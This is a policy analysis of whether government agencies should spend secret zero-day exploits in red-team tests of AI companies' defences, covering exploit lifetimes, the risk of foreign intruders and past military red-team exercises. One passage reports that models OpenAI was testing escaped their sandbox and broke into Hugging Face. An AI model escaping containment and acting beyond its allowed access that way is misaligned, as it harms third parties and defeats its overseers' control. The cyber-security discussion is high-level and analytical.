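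The company's own systems could also expose the exploit. A company that takes state attackers seriously will keep detailed records of what its machines do. A failed exploit can leave suspicious traces on the device, which is why some government buyers pay for extensive reliability testing. A program that crashes during the attempt may automatically send its maker a report, and security software may send its maker a sample of the implant, as in the Kaspersky case.

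Most of the people who would investigate have no security clearance. Foreign nationals generally cannot get one, and AI companies recruit worldwide. Engineers also move between rival companies and take what they know with them. Google, one possible test target, also makes Chrome and Android and employs Project Zero.

Consent allows some precautions that are not possible in a foreign operation. The company could turn off automatic sample submission on selected machines, store the logs where only cleared staff can read them, and tell a few people in advance what to ignore. But each of these precautions weakens the defences that the test is supposed to measure, so the company learns less about whether it would have caught a real intruder.

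### Fixing the hole without burning the exploit

Even if the agency keeps the exploit secret during the test, the company will want to fix whatever the testers found. How much the agency loses depends on whose software contains the flaw.

If the flaw is in the company's own code, such as an internal tool for managing training runs, the company can repair it and nobody else needs to know. The agency loses almost nothing, because its foreign targets don't use that tool. It also loses little by revealing misconfigured permissions and careless password handling. A test can uncover many such problems after the initial break-in, and the company can fix them without learning how the testers got in.

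If the exploit relies on a flaw in a browser, an operating system or a network device, the vendor has to fix it, and the fix goes to every user. The corrected code is also public if the software is open source. Criminals and other attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out the flaw the agency had kept secret, and could briefly use it against anyone who has not updated.

The company could try to work around the flaw by disabling the vulnerable feature, isolating the affected machines or switching to another product. These measures can be worth taking anyway, because they also protect against undiscovered flaws. But a sudden change to one feature gives engineers a strong hint about where to look for the flaw, and a new product brings new flaws. The testers would also know that other AI companies using the original product remain exposed.

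The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell vendors about flaws. Its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. According to DeSombre Bernsen, agencies must submit individual exploits they buy to this process, but they can get a waiver if they have a pressing national security need to use them immediately.

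An agency has therefore normally kept an exploit only after a review in which somebody argued that its intelligence value outweighed the public's interest in a repair. Using the exploit in a test puts that value at risk. A successful test also strengthens the case for disclosure, because officials then know that the flaw gives access to a company with critical model weights. The waiver seems a poor fit for a test, because the agency and the company plan the test well in advance.

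The process does give the agency one chance to use an exploit with little loss of intelligence. If the government has already decided to disclose a flaw, the agency could use it in a test just before telling the vendor, but every other user would stay exposed during the delay.

### How long would the exploit have lasted anyway?

An agency loses little by exposing an exploit that would have stopped working next month anyway, so it needs some idea of how long the exploit would otherwise last. The best-known estimate comes from a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Andy Bogart. They obtained records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private research group that they called BUSBY and treated as a proxy for a state's hacking unit.

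Because many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, the researchers estimated their lifetimes with Kaplan–Meier analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive. The average life was 6.9 years, but a quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

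They also estimated how often outsiders discover the same flaw. They divided the period into intervals, calculated the share of the stock that others had found and published by the end of each, and removed those flaws before moving to the next. The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals.

These results do not fit together well. The average life of 6.9 years comes from an exponential curve, which assumes that flaws die at a constant rate. That rate would be about 13% a year, more than twice the median of 5.7%. A median barely reflects unusually bad years, which may explain part of the gap, and the two measures may not count exactly the same deaths. An agency deciding whether to use an exploit cares about death from any cause, so 13% is the safer figure for planning.

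A critique published soon afterward on the website of the security company Flashpoint pointed out that nobody could check the closed dataset, and that 20 to 30 exploits had been removed from it as too sensitive. Those may well have been among the most valuable. The critique also objected that the rate of rediscovery ranged from under 1% to 40% depending on the interval. This objection is weaker, because the lower figure is for 90 days and the higher one is for all fourteen years, when outsiders would naturally find more.

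The study measured how often flaws become public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that the greater worry is a hostile agency finding a flaw and keeping it secret, which no public dataset measures.

Herr, Schneier and Morris used software vendors' records instead in *Taking Stock* (2017). At least two independent parties had found 12.7% of the more than 2,600 flaws they examined. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. The paper's first version reported 15% to 20%, but they had mistakenly counted duplicates generated by Google's automatic testing system, as they explained in *What You See Is What You Get* on Lawfare.

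Even the corrected rates probably overstate the risk to an elite exploit. People who report flaws for rewards often look in the same places with the same tools, while an intelligence agency can build an exploit from flaws that others would find too hard to use. Of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA exploits, one had already been found in use by somebody else and repaired, though Herr and colleagues warn against concluding much from so few cases.

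Tierney and colleagues later found much shorter lifetimes. They examined 233 flaws from 2014 to 2022, most of which attackers had used before a fix existed. They measured each lifetime from the product's last major release before the flaw was discovered until the flaw was fixed. The median was 63 days for desktop software, including browsers, 91 days for phones, and 510 days for business network and email systems, though the last figure is based on only ten flaws.

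Much of the difference from 6.9 years comes from the method. Ablon and Bogart's data included exploits that nobody had caught, whereas flaws enter the later dataset only after someone discovers them. The start date is also an assumption, since a flaw may be much older than the last major release. The comparison between products is more useful for planning a test. A browser exploit may have only months left, while one for a router or mail server could stay useful to an agency for years.

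### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an agency uses the same exploit in four quarterly tests, the frequency Nevo proposed, and each test has a 10% chance of exposing it. If the chances are independent, the probability that the exploit stays secret through all four tests is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves about a 34% chance of exposure over the year.

Suppose, using invented figures, that losing an ordinary exploit would cost $20 million in replacement work and missed intelligence, and losing a rare one that provides the only access to an important ministry would cost $200 million. The expected losses are then about $7 million and $69 million.

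To estimate the benefit, suppose that the theft of a company's weights would cost the United States $10 billion, and that finding and closing one serious hole lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point. Closing the hole is then worth $100 million. But using the exploit adds this value only if it finds a hole that a test without it would have missed. The table shows how likely testers must be to find such a hole during the year for the exploit's use to break even.

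| Chance of exposure per test | Chance over four tests | Break-even, ordinary exploit | Break-even, rare exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 34% | 7% | 69% |
| 25% | 68% | 14% | Never |
| 100%, because the vendor repairs the flaw | 100% | 20% | Never |

With these numbers, an ordinary exploit is worth using even if it has only a modest chance of revealing something new, but using the rare one makes sense only if exposure is very unlikely. The last row may be the most realistic for a programme that requires quick repairs, as Nevo's does, because the agency would lose the exploit once the flaw was repaired, even if the test stayed secret.

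The calculation treats the four chances as independent, but a company that has kept logs from the first test will find it easier to recognise the second. It also leaves out the chance that the exploit would have stopped working that year without any test, which makes the added loss somewhat smaller. And it leaves out the benefit of a repair, which protects millions of other users and could outweigh everything else in the table if an adversary already knows about the flaw.

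### When would an agency spend one?

An agency has the strongest case for using a secret exploit when the company holds model weights that a rival state badly wants, the company has already fixed its ordinary weaknesses, and the exploit will probably stop working soon anyway. Testers can then learn how staff respond to a tool they have never seen. A company that recognises known attack software well may still miss an intruder who uses none of it. If an adversary probably knows about the same flaw, the agency also has a good reason to get it fixed.

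An agency that wants to hold back can reply that it already knows the exploit works. Using it again on the same version of the same browser would teach the agency little, and the company mostly needs to know what happens after the break-in. Real attackers also often succeed without zero-days. DeSombre Bernsen found that simple methods, including deceptive emails and flaws that the target has not patched, are often the most effective. The United States would be giving up a scarce tool to demonstrate a route that an attacker might not need.

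American buying habits also suggest that agencies would hold back their best exploits. DeSombre Bernsen describes US agencies as cautious customers who highly value stealth, reliability and trust, and so tend to buy small numbers of very expensive exploits. China's system uses shorter contracts, outsources operations and keeps using exploits after the flaws are public. An American agency therefore probably loses more from each exposure than a Chinese one does. Some American agencies even refuse to let a supplier sell the same exploit to another part of the US government, so they are unlikely to volunteer it for a test at a private company.

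The agency would also bear the loss, while the company and the country received most of the benefit. Even if a test were worthwhile for the United States, the unit that owned the exploit could reasonably refuse unless someone above it ordered the test or paid for a replacement. Left to itself, the unit might give up a browser exploit that would soon stop working, but it would probably keep a rare exploit that worked against a foreign ministry's network equipment.

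## What if foreign intruders are already inside the company being tested?

A company's promise to keep an agency's tools secret doesn't protect them from an intruder the company hasn't noticed. If a foreign intelligence service already has access to the network, the testers would expose their exploit to the people they most want to hide it from. The agency might then keep using the tool abroad without knowing it had been seen.

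### What an intruder could collect

An intruder who can read the company's network traffic may be able to record an exploit as it passes between machines. One who controls the machine under attack can copy the implant from its disk or memory. An intruder with access to the security team's logs would see which programs ran, which accounts they used and which outside servers they contacted.

A foreign service with access to a test target's records could reconstruct the testers' work in detail, as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, later did with a July 2026 intrusion. Models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into the platform, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

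Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had broken in, but did not at first know which model was behind it. Similarly, whenever an alarm went off at a company under test, staff would have to work out whether the testers or a real attacker had caused it. An intruder who had read the test plan in somebody's email could move around the company's systems on the test dates, while staff assumed any odd activity was part of the test.

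The testers' report may be more useful to an intruder than the exploit, since it lists weaknesses that a skilled team has already shown to be exploitable. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports a former OpenAI researcher's claim that a red team found a flaw that would let any employee remove model weights undetected, and that the company recorded it in internal documents and Slack channels but left it open for months. This is one person's account, but a hacker did get into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where staff discussed their work, and could have read a list of open flaws on the same system just as easily.

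### Two American tools in Chinese hands

Security researchers have documented two cases in which Chinese hacking groups used Equation Group tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. In both cases there is strong evidence that the tools were American, but nobody outside the groups knows for certain how they got them.

Buckeye, also known as APT3, had been spying mainly on American organisations since at least 2009. Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in 2019, dates the group's first known use of an Equation Group tool to 31 March 2016, against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later Buckeye attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Both attacks came more than four months before the Shadow Brokers first appeared, and over a year before they released the tool.

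Buckeye broke in with a program called Bemstour, which combined two Windows flaws unknown to Microsoft. Two of the exploits that later leaked used only one of these flaws. Bemstour then installed a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor. Unlike the leaked version, this variant supported newer versions of Windows and had an extra layer of disguise, which Symantec thought its original developers might have added. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's software for managing such tools, so it probably had only a few pieces of the collection.

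Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from recorded network traffic, possibly after watching an Equation Group attack. It found less evidence that Buckeye had got into a poorly secured Equation Group server or that a rogue member or associate of Equation Group had leaked the tools. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the European Union's institutions, summarised the finding more cautiously, saying that Buckeye "may have used" such a tool.

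The capture was useful for a long time. Attackers kept using Bemstour until at least September 2018, although Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017. Symantec found a version date-stamped 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft fixed the second flaw.

In the other case, the Chinese group APT31 seems to have obtained the actual files. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) examines an exploit that gives full control of a Windows machine to an attacker who can already run a program on it. The security team at Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor, caught the exploit and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to APT31.

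Itkin and Cohen, of the security company Check Point, searched for other files containing one of Jian's distinctive tables. They found two Equation Group tools from 2013, one of which, EpMe, exploited the same flaw. Two teams can find a flaw independently, so the researchers compared the code. Both exploits laid out a set of fake objects in memory in the same way. They also shared several arbitrary values that did not affect whether the attack worked, including a two-character string.

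Jian even contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group had needed that code for a related exploit. Its presence in Jian is good evidence that APT31's programmers copied the Equation Group's work, apparently without understanding what the code was for.

The date stamps in Jian's files are from October 2014 and May 2015. Programmers can forge date stamps, but Microsoft repaired the flaw a month before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe, so APT31 can't have copied it from the public leak. Nor is recorded traffic a likely source, because the group had both the 32-bit and the 64-bit versions. Itkin and Cohen suggested three possibilities:

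- APT31 captured the files when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target.
- It captured them on a third party's network that both groups had entered.
- It stole them from the Equation Group's own infrastructure.

An AI company with an unnoticed Chinese intruder would be such a third-party network. If APT31 got EpMe that way, the Equation Group lost the exploit to a group it wasn't targeting, which then probably used it against American targets for about two years before anyone caught it.

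### How likely is an intruder?

Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, wrote that all the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. They had interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals and staff at the companies. The claim that every company is penetrated closely follows the assessment of one former defence official with long counterintelligence experience. Harris and Harris don't identify a particular intruder, machine or date. Parts of the report are redacted, so they may have evidence that readers can't assess. The claim also helps their case for much more government involvement in securing AI research.

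Harris and Harris advise readers to assume that China knows the AI companies' algorithmic secrets, some of which they say could pass between experts in a ten-minute conversation. Even if they are right, the testers' tools might be safe, because an employee can pass on a research idea without having the access needed to record an exploit on a colleague's laptop. The danger to the testers comes from someone with continuing access to traffic, logs or machines. Such access is less likely than a leak of some kind.

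Most of the public incidents do not involve that sort of access. A jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage in January 2026, according to Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. Ding had used his insider access to take more than 2,000 pages of secret documents about AI while quietly setting up a company in China. OpenAI's executives reportedly believed that the hacker who breached the company in 2023 was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

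In 2026, a wave of attacks targeted software that AI developers use. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill*, the attackers put backdoors on developers' computers and stole data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google attributed one of the largest attacks to hackers linked to North Korea. A backdoor on an engineer's computer could let an intruder watch a test, though the newsletter does not establish that any intruder kept such access at a leading AI company.

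There is also some evidence on the other side. Google reported that state-backed groups had not breached frontier models, according to a February summary by Paganini (2026) in *Google*. But Google can only report what it detects, and a spy could read an AI company's security logs without touching a model.

Officials have been more careful than Harris and Harris. In its December statement about foreign spies, the NSA named the companies' "models, research, and people" as targets (quoted in Lotz) but did not say that any spy had succeeded. The NSA seemed to be answering reports that it had slowed down cryptography research, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), so the statement was hardly a full account of the threat. Intelligence officials had also worried that China could steal the companies' work on breaking encryption (VandeHei), again a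 risk and not a known theft. The September warning that the NSA (2026) issued with two other agencies was about distillation.

Witnesses before Congress gave similar warnings. David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June that American companies and researchers "are all fair targets" for Chinese intelligence, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026). At a hearing in July, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) does not report any witness saying that spies were already inside the companies. Feith mentioned a frontier model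 stolen from a compromised AI company, but only in a hypothetical future war over Taiwan.

The public evidence therefore doesn't show that intruders are "almost certainly" inside, but it doesn't justify much confidence that they are absent either, because the best intruders are the least likely to appear in it. GCHQ was inside Belgacom for about two years before the company found the malware. An agency about to use a valuable exploit at a company it hadn't checked would be sensible to treat an intruder as a serious possibility.

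### Precautions and what they cost

The obvious precaution is to have specialists search the company's logs, memory and network traffic for intruders before the test. But the search would also make the company a less realistic target. The specialists would find forgotten accounts and misconfigured machines, which the company would presumably fix, and the security staff might become more alert than usual.

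A search that finds nothing helps less than it may seem. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 30% chance of an intruder at a company, and that an intruder who is there has a 50% chance of capturing the testers' exploit. Using the exploit then carries a 15% risk of handing it to a foreign service. Suppose also that a search would find an intruder 60% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance that one is still there is:

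(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

The risk of losing the exploit falls to about 7%. If the agency used the same exploit at four companies and the risks were independent, the chance of losing it would be about 48% without searches and 26% with them. The risks may not be independent, since a state that has found a way into one company will probably try it on the others.

The testers and their contacts can also keep the plan off the company's systems by meeting in person and using separate laptops and phones. This barely reduces the test's realism and may even increase it, because fewer employees learn that a test is coming. But if the defenders do well and notice something strange, they will discuss it in their usual channels and attach samples, and an intruder can read all of it. To prevent this, someone who knows about the test would have to step in early, and the company would never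 find out how its staff would have handled the rest of the attack. Separate devices also offer no protection if one of the few people who know about the test is working for the foreign service.

Disposable tools limit what an intruder can gain. The agency could keep separate software and servers for tests and use an exploit it no longer needs, but that would test the company against something weaker than the attack it is worried about. Encrypting a valuable tool protects it only partly. Jian's outer layer would not unpack without a password, so the file alone was of limited use, but Itkin and Cohen managed to obtain the password. The attackers had to type it in the command that started the program, and many companies log such commands, so an intruder with access to the logs might only need to look it up.

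A more thorough option is to run the sensitive part of the test on a clean segment, a group of newly installed machines with their own monitoring and no connection to the rest of the network. The testers could then use a better exploit with less worry that intruders would see it. But the segment would lack the old accounts, hastily waived rules and tired administrators that real attackers rely on, so the testers would learn about the design of the defences but little about how people run them. New machines may not be clean either. Harris and Harris warn that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, many of which could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage.

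Who keeps the report affects the repairs more than the test. The agency could keep the full version on a classified system and let a few cleared employees read it there. The engineers who fix the flaws would get only the instructions they needed, not an explanation of how the testers had combined several weaknesses. Without that explanation, they would work more slowly and might fix the wrong thing. They would also record their work in the company's ordinary systems, where an intruder could follow it, so the most dangerous flaws should be fixed before anyone writes much down. Government storage is also risky. The CIA lost Vault 7 from an internal network, and Nextgov reported in November 2026 that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system of the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence's office.

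### The test might catch the intruder

The possibility of an intruder is also a reason to test the company. Testers look for the same routes as real attackers, so they may find somebody else's tools. The extra monitoring around a test may also detect activity unrelated to it. An agency normally gains no foreign intelligence from attacking a friendly company, but finding a Chinese or Russian implant there would give it valuable intelligence.

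US Cyber Command already does something similar abroad. Since 2018 it has run "hunt-forward" missions, in which an American team looks for intruders on a foreign government's networks at that government's invitation. One team was working in Ukraine shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The host gets help removing the intruders, and the Americans learn about tools that an adversary may also be using against the United States. Cyber Command has exposed some of these adversary tools by publishing malware its teams found, so that security companies could block it.

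Hunt-forward teams can do all this without attacking their hosts. They bring sensors and analysts, and the main secret they risk is how much the United States knows about the intruder's methods, which the intruder might guess from where the team looks. The missions are therefore a good precedent for searching an AI company but a weak one for using a secret exploit there. Feith's proposal for voluntary government security assessments of companies with strategically important technology would fit the same model, although Feith does not mention hunt-forward missions.

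If the search finds a foreign service, there is little reason left to use the secret exploit. The company no longer needs a demonstration that a state could get in, and it can study the route the intruder took. The agency may then want to watch the intruder for a few months to learn its methods, while the company will want it removed before it reaches the weights.

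## Have government red teams used their best tools in past tests?

American government teams have attacked their own side's computers, with permission, since at least 1995. Most public accounts of these tests describe simple tools, and none describes a team using a secret exploit that an agency also relied on abroad. The accounts are much less clear about why. Agencies may have held back their best tools to protect them, or the testers may have got in so easily that they didn't need them.

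| Test | Attackers and target | Tools | Main limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible Receiver 97 (1997) | A team led by the NSA against US military networks | Software anyone could download | Unclassified systems only; reportedly no secret zero-days | Full control of machines on more than 35 government networks, by one account |
| Weapon-system tests (2012–17) | Military test teams against weapons under development | Simple to moderate | Usually a few days to a few weeks | Serious flaws in nearly every system |
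| Military exercises (fiscal 2018) | Military red teams against US commands and networks | Short of what advanced state attackers have | Not public in detail | Break-ins becoming harder |
| Mock attacks on nuclear plants | Trained attackers against a plant's guards | Simulated weapons and explosives | A written ceiling on the attackers' strength | Significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants tested in the 1990s |

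### Eligible Receiver 97

The US military's Joint Staff ran Eligible Receiver 97, the precedent that Banerjee and Aarne cite for their proposed tests, in June 1997 without warning the people who would have to respond. A red team led by the NSA played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba that wanted to force the US to change its policies towards those countries.

The intrusion into US Pacific Command and other military networks was real, but the attack on power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight cities was a tabletop game. The exercise also had a physical part, which Martelle (2018) pieced together from declassified documents in *Eligible Receiver 97*, in which people playing North Korean special forces hijacked a ship at sea. John Hamre, deputy secretary of defense from 1997 to 1999, recalled in Frontline's interview *John Hamre* (2003) that the department received messages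 from the attackers on its own computers. He guessed that the team had only made a theoretical argument about the electricity system, so claims that it could have blacked out the country deserve less weight than the results against military networks.

*Defense Exercises Test U.S. Ability to Deter Cyber Attack* (Ellis, 1998) reports that Ellie Padgett, a deputy chief in the NSA office that supplied the red team, told a congressional briefing that "a small team of savvy people" had used readily available hacking tools. The team started by collecting unclassified material from the internet. *Four Days in June*, a Security Magazine article for the exercise's twentieth anniversary, adds that the rules barred classified zero-day code. It also gives the figure of more than 35 networks. Its author was a friend of the two former NSA officials interviewed, so the more dramatic details need some caution,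 but its description of the tools agrees with Padgett's account at the time.

Hamre put the team's success rate at a tenth of one percent, which was enough because full control of one machine can give access to the rest of a network. He said that for the first three days the players did not believe they were under cyber attack. The NSA's director told the Senate that a moderately sophisticated adversary with fewer than thirty people and very little money could do considerable damage to poorly protected targets (Minihan (1998), in *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*).

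The exercise also tested the easier targets. A Pentagon spokesman said in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998) that it covered only unclassified systems, and that other testers checked many of the classified ones fairly regularly. Those tests would be a better guide to how agencies treat a well-defended target, but the tools used in them are not public.

Using public tools made the aftermath much simpler. According to the briefing slides *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, the NSA had soon given about 80% of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that runs the military's networks, and expected to finish compiling the rest by August. Specialists were already visiting the affected commands to help. Attackers who use only public tools can explain their methods without revealing secrets, which largely avoids the conflict between quick repairs and secrecy that Nevo's proposal leaves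 open.

Security Magazine reports that the exercise also uncovered foreign spies already inside the networks. William Crowell, then the NSA's deputy director, recalled that most people reacted with disbelief. If those spies watched the red team, they saw software they could have downloaded themselves.

### Why did the NSA team use public tools?

Richard Marshall, an NSA lawyer who helped design the exercise, told Security Magazine that he had to convince the top lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department, and later the attorney general, that it would not disclose penetration techniques, "i.e. 'sources and methods'". His account is the best evidence that officials worried about exposing their methods, even though the target was their own military.

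But Marshall also had to give several other assurances, including that the team would not break the law or bring down the internet. Marshall does not say that the ban on secret code was meant to protect that code. A lawyer worried about damage might have wanted the same ban, since well-known tools are more predictable.

The team may also have avoided the NSA's best exploits because of the exercise's purpose. The planners wanted to find out how the government would cope with an attack by weaker states, and NSA officials later used the results to warn that such attacks were cheap. If the team had used the agency's best exploits, sceptics could have replied that few adversaries had anything similar.

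Keith Abernethy, the red team's chief targeting officer, said afterwards that "we only played about 30% of what we could have" (Martelle). Abernethy may have meant that the NSA kept its secret tools in reserve, but may equally have meant that the team had more targets on its list, or more attacks with the same public software. The remark shows that the team could have done more damage, but not which tools it would have used.

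The planners also had good reason to expect that public tools would be enough. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, testified that the Defense Department had launched 38,000 test attacks on its own systems in 1995. Of these, 65% succeeded and 63% went completely undetected, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Attack* (1998). A Justice Department official later told PBS that the department's testers could get into about 88% of their targets within a week, using tools from the internet.

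### Testing weapons with simple tools

Simple tools still worked twenty years later. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed tests of weapons under development. It found that between 2012 and 2017 testers discovered flaws that could stop a system from carrying out its mission in nearly all the major programmes they tested. A team of two got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

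Defenders often missed the attacks, even when the testers made no effort to hide. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the next team used the same flaws to get in.

The Defense Department sorts attackers into four tiers: nascent, limited, moderate and advanced. A moderate attacker can write custom malware and reach some isolated networks. An advanced one can run long operations that combine several sources of intelligence, which is closer to what an AI company would face from an elite state. The tests GAO reviewed tended to portray nascent to moderate attackers, so they mostly left out the advanced tier.

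Many of the limits were on time and scope rather than tools. Most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, while a determined adversary could spend months or years. One team could not attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon relied on it. Another could not attack through classified networks because of security concerns. Testers generally did not test industrial control systems, and the tests did not cover counterfeit parts. GAO concluded that the department probably did not know the full extent of its weapons' vulnerabilities.

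GAO does not attribute any of these limits to a wish to protect secret exploits. Testers with little time look for the easiest way in, and they usually found one. They would have had no reason to ask an intelligence agency for a rare exploit when the default password was on the internet. But these systems were unusually easy to break into. Officials told GAO that until about 2014 weapons programmes paid little attention to cybersecurity, and many programme offices had tried to avoid being tested. A company that has prepared for state attackers should be harder to break into.

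The testers imitated a stronger attacker without better tools by asking for details of a system's design and sometimes starting with more access than an outsider would have. Some program officials complained that this was unrealistic. Test organisations and NSA officials replied that it made up for the time and money a real adversary could spend. An AI company could do the same by giving testers network diagrams or an ordinary employee's account, which would save them months of work and expose no agency secrets.

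### How far do military red teams fall short?

In fiscal 2003, Congress set up the Cyber Assessment Program under the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to find out whether military commands could keep working under attack. DOT&E pays for red teams, in its words, "to emulate realistic adversaries" during major exercises.

Edwards (2019), in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*, reports that by fiscal 2018 those teams were finding it harder to get into military networks, but the office estimated that defences were not improving faster than potential adversaries' capabilities. MeriTalk, a technology news site, quotes the office as saying that there was still a gap between the red teams and the "advanced persistent threat", meaning skilled attackers, usually working for a state, who stay in a network for a long time.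 The assessments drew on 50 tests with commands and military services and nearly 70 other events.

The gap may exist because red teams have too few skilled people, too little time or poor tools. They also belong to a different part of the government from the units that break into foreign ministries, and may never have had access to those units' exploits. In that case, even if a military red team used its best tools, they could be much weaker than the best American tools.

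Later evidence fits this explanation. According to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025), the office's January 2025 annual report found that its testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against several new technologies, including cyber. *Cobalt Strike* (Wray and Phipps, 2024), by two operators from the office's cyber team, discusses how hard it is to vet red-team tools. The program Cobalt Strike is commercial software for simulating attacks, and criminals use it too. The article suggests that even specialist Pentagon testers work partly with products that anyone with enough money can buy, though it reveals little about what else the team has.

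DOT&E's newest edition, the *2025 Annual Report*, calls for "significant and sustained investments" in facilities that can imitate threats based on software, AI and other new technologies. It does not include a new measurement of the gap between red teams and state attackers. The 2018 finding is therefore the clearest public statement of that gap, but it is too old to show how wide the gap is now.

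### Nuclear plants: a ceiling on the attacker

Guards at American nuclear power plants face mock attackers who try to reach and disable safety equipment. In 2005 Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to hold these exercises at each plant at least once every three years. The trained attackers use weapons fitted with lasers instead of live ammunition. The plant knows the date in advance, partly so that a second shift of armed guards can protect it during the exercise.

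The Commission limits the attackers' strength with a "design basis threat", a description of the adversary a plant must be able to defeat. The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and who have automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. Details such as the number of attackers are secret. The Commission does not require plant owners to design defences against an attack by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else.

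So the mock attackers hold back because the government has limited how much protection it demands from a private company, which has little to do with sources and methods. It relies on the police and the armed forces to defend against stronger attackers. This makes the exercises fair to the plant's owner, but the results depend on where the government sets the limit. Congress's auditors reported in 2006 that the Commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft of the threat that plants must defend against after the industry objected. The Commission said it made the changes because of further analysis.

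A government could set a similar ceiling for AI companies, perhaps around OC4, on the grounds that no company can be expected to defeat an elite state alone. But the nuclear arrangement assumes that the state will defend against attackers above the ceiling. Soldiers can surround a power plant, but nobody has yet worked out who would defend a company's network against an attacker it can't stop. A test with such a ceiling would also leave out the attackers that Nevo wants to imitate.

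### Has any agency attacked an AI company's defences?

No public account appears to describe the NSA, US Cyber Command or a British agency carrying out a test attack on an AI company's defences. Banerjee and Aarne present their programme as something the government has yet to organise, which suggests that no well-known programme already existed.

The agencies' known work with AI companies mostly concerns models, not the companies' own security. The 2026 tests of Anthropic's model Mythos on classified systems concerned the model's abilities, and Britain's AI Security Institute also evaluates models. The NSA's deputy director discussed the US government's voluntary testing programme in August 2026 but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta.

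The Pentagon has also been preparing to test the AI it uses. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E's cyber programme worked with military red teams and outside researchers on ways to assess AI systems before commands received them. That work is closer to an attack test, but the target is a military system. The office has also listed testing in commercial cloud environments as a challenge (DOT&E). AI companies rely heavily on these environments, so its red teams might need new skills and agreements before they could test an AI company properly.

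The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that no test has happened. A company would not want to advertise its weaknesses, and the NSA rarely discusses its red team's work. In *NSA* (Musgrave, 2015), a journalist used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the agency for a red-team report that the State Department's inspector general had said the NSA produced. If outsiders have to learn about a test of government systems this way, they could easily miss a secret test of a private company.

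### Secrecy, or no need for anything better?

Simple tools were good enough to get into most of the systems in these tests, but that only partly explains why the testers used them. In Eligible Receiver, the planners ruled out secret code before they knew how the attack would go. The 1995 results may have convinced them that they would lose little by doing so, but Marshall's account shows that officials were also thinking about protecting methods. For the weapons tests, the more convincing explanation is that the testers didn't need better tools, because they kept succeeding and GAO describes many ordinary limits on their work.

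The fiscal 2018 exercises are harder to explain by saying that red teams used simple tools only because they worked. Military networks had become harder to enter, so the teams should have brought better tools, but the Pentagon's test office reported that they still fell short of advanced attackers. Either somebody kept the better tools from them, or they lacked the people, money and time to use them well. It is unclear from the public reports which was the case.

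None of these cases shows whether an agency would use a secret tool against a company that had held off every public one. The first test of an AI company might not show this either, because the testers may get in with n-days, which are publicly known flaws that the company has not fixed. If the testers fail, how strongly that result supports the company's security will depend heavily on which tools they left out.

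The most useful evidence would be the original rules of engagement, with the reasons for excluding each tool. A ban on zero-days would support the secrecy explanation if the reason given was "to protect current operations", but not if it was that the team was playing North Korea. The rules for Eligible Receiver may still exist. Michael Sare, who led the red team, and Abernethy have campaigned for years to get the exercise declassified, but many of the released slides are heavily redacted.

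Requests made during a test would be even more revealing. If a red team ran out of public tools and asked an intelligence unit for an exploit, the unit might refuse, citing the risk of exposure or the team's lack of training to use the exploit safely. If red teams almost never made such requests, even against hard targets, that would suggest either that they managed without secret tools or that they knew asking was pointless.

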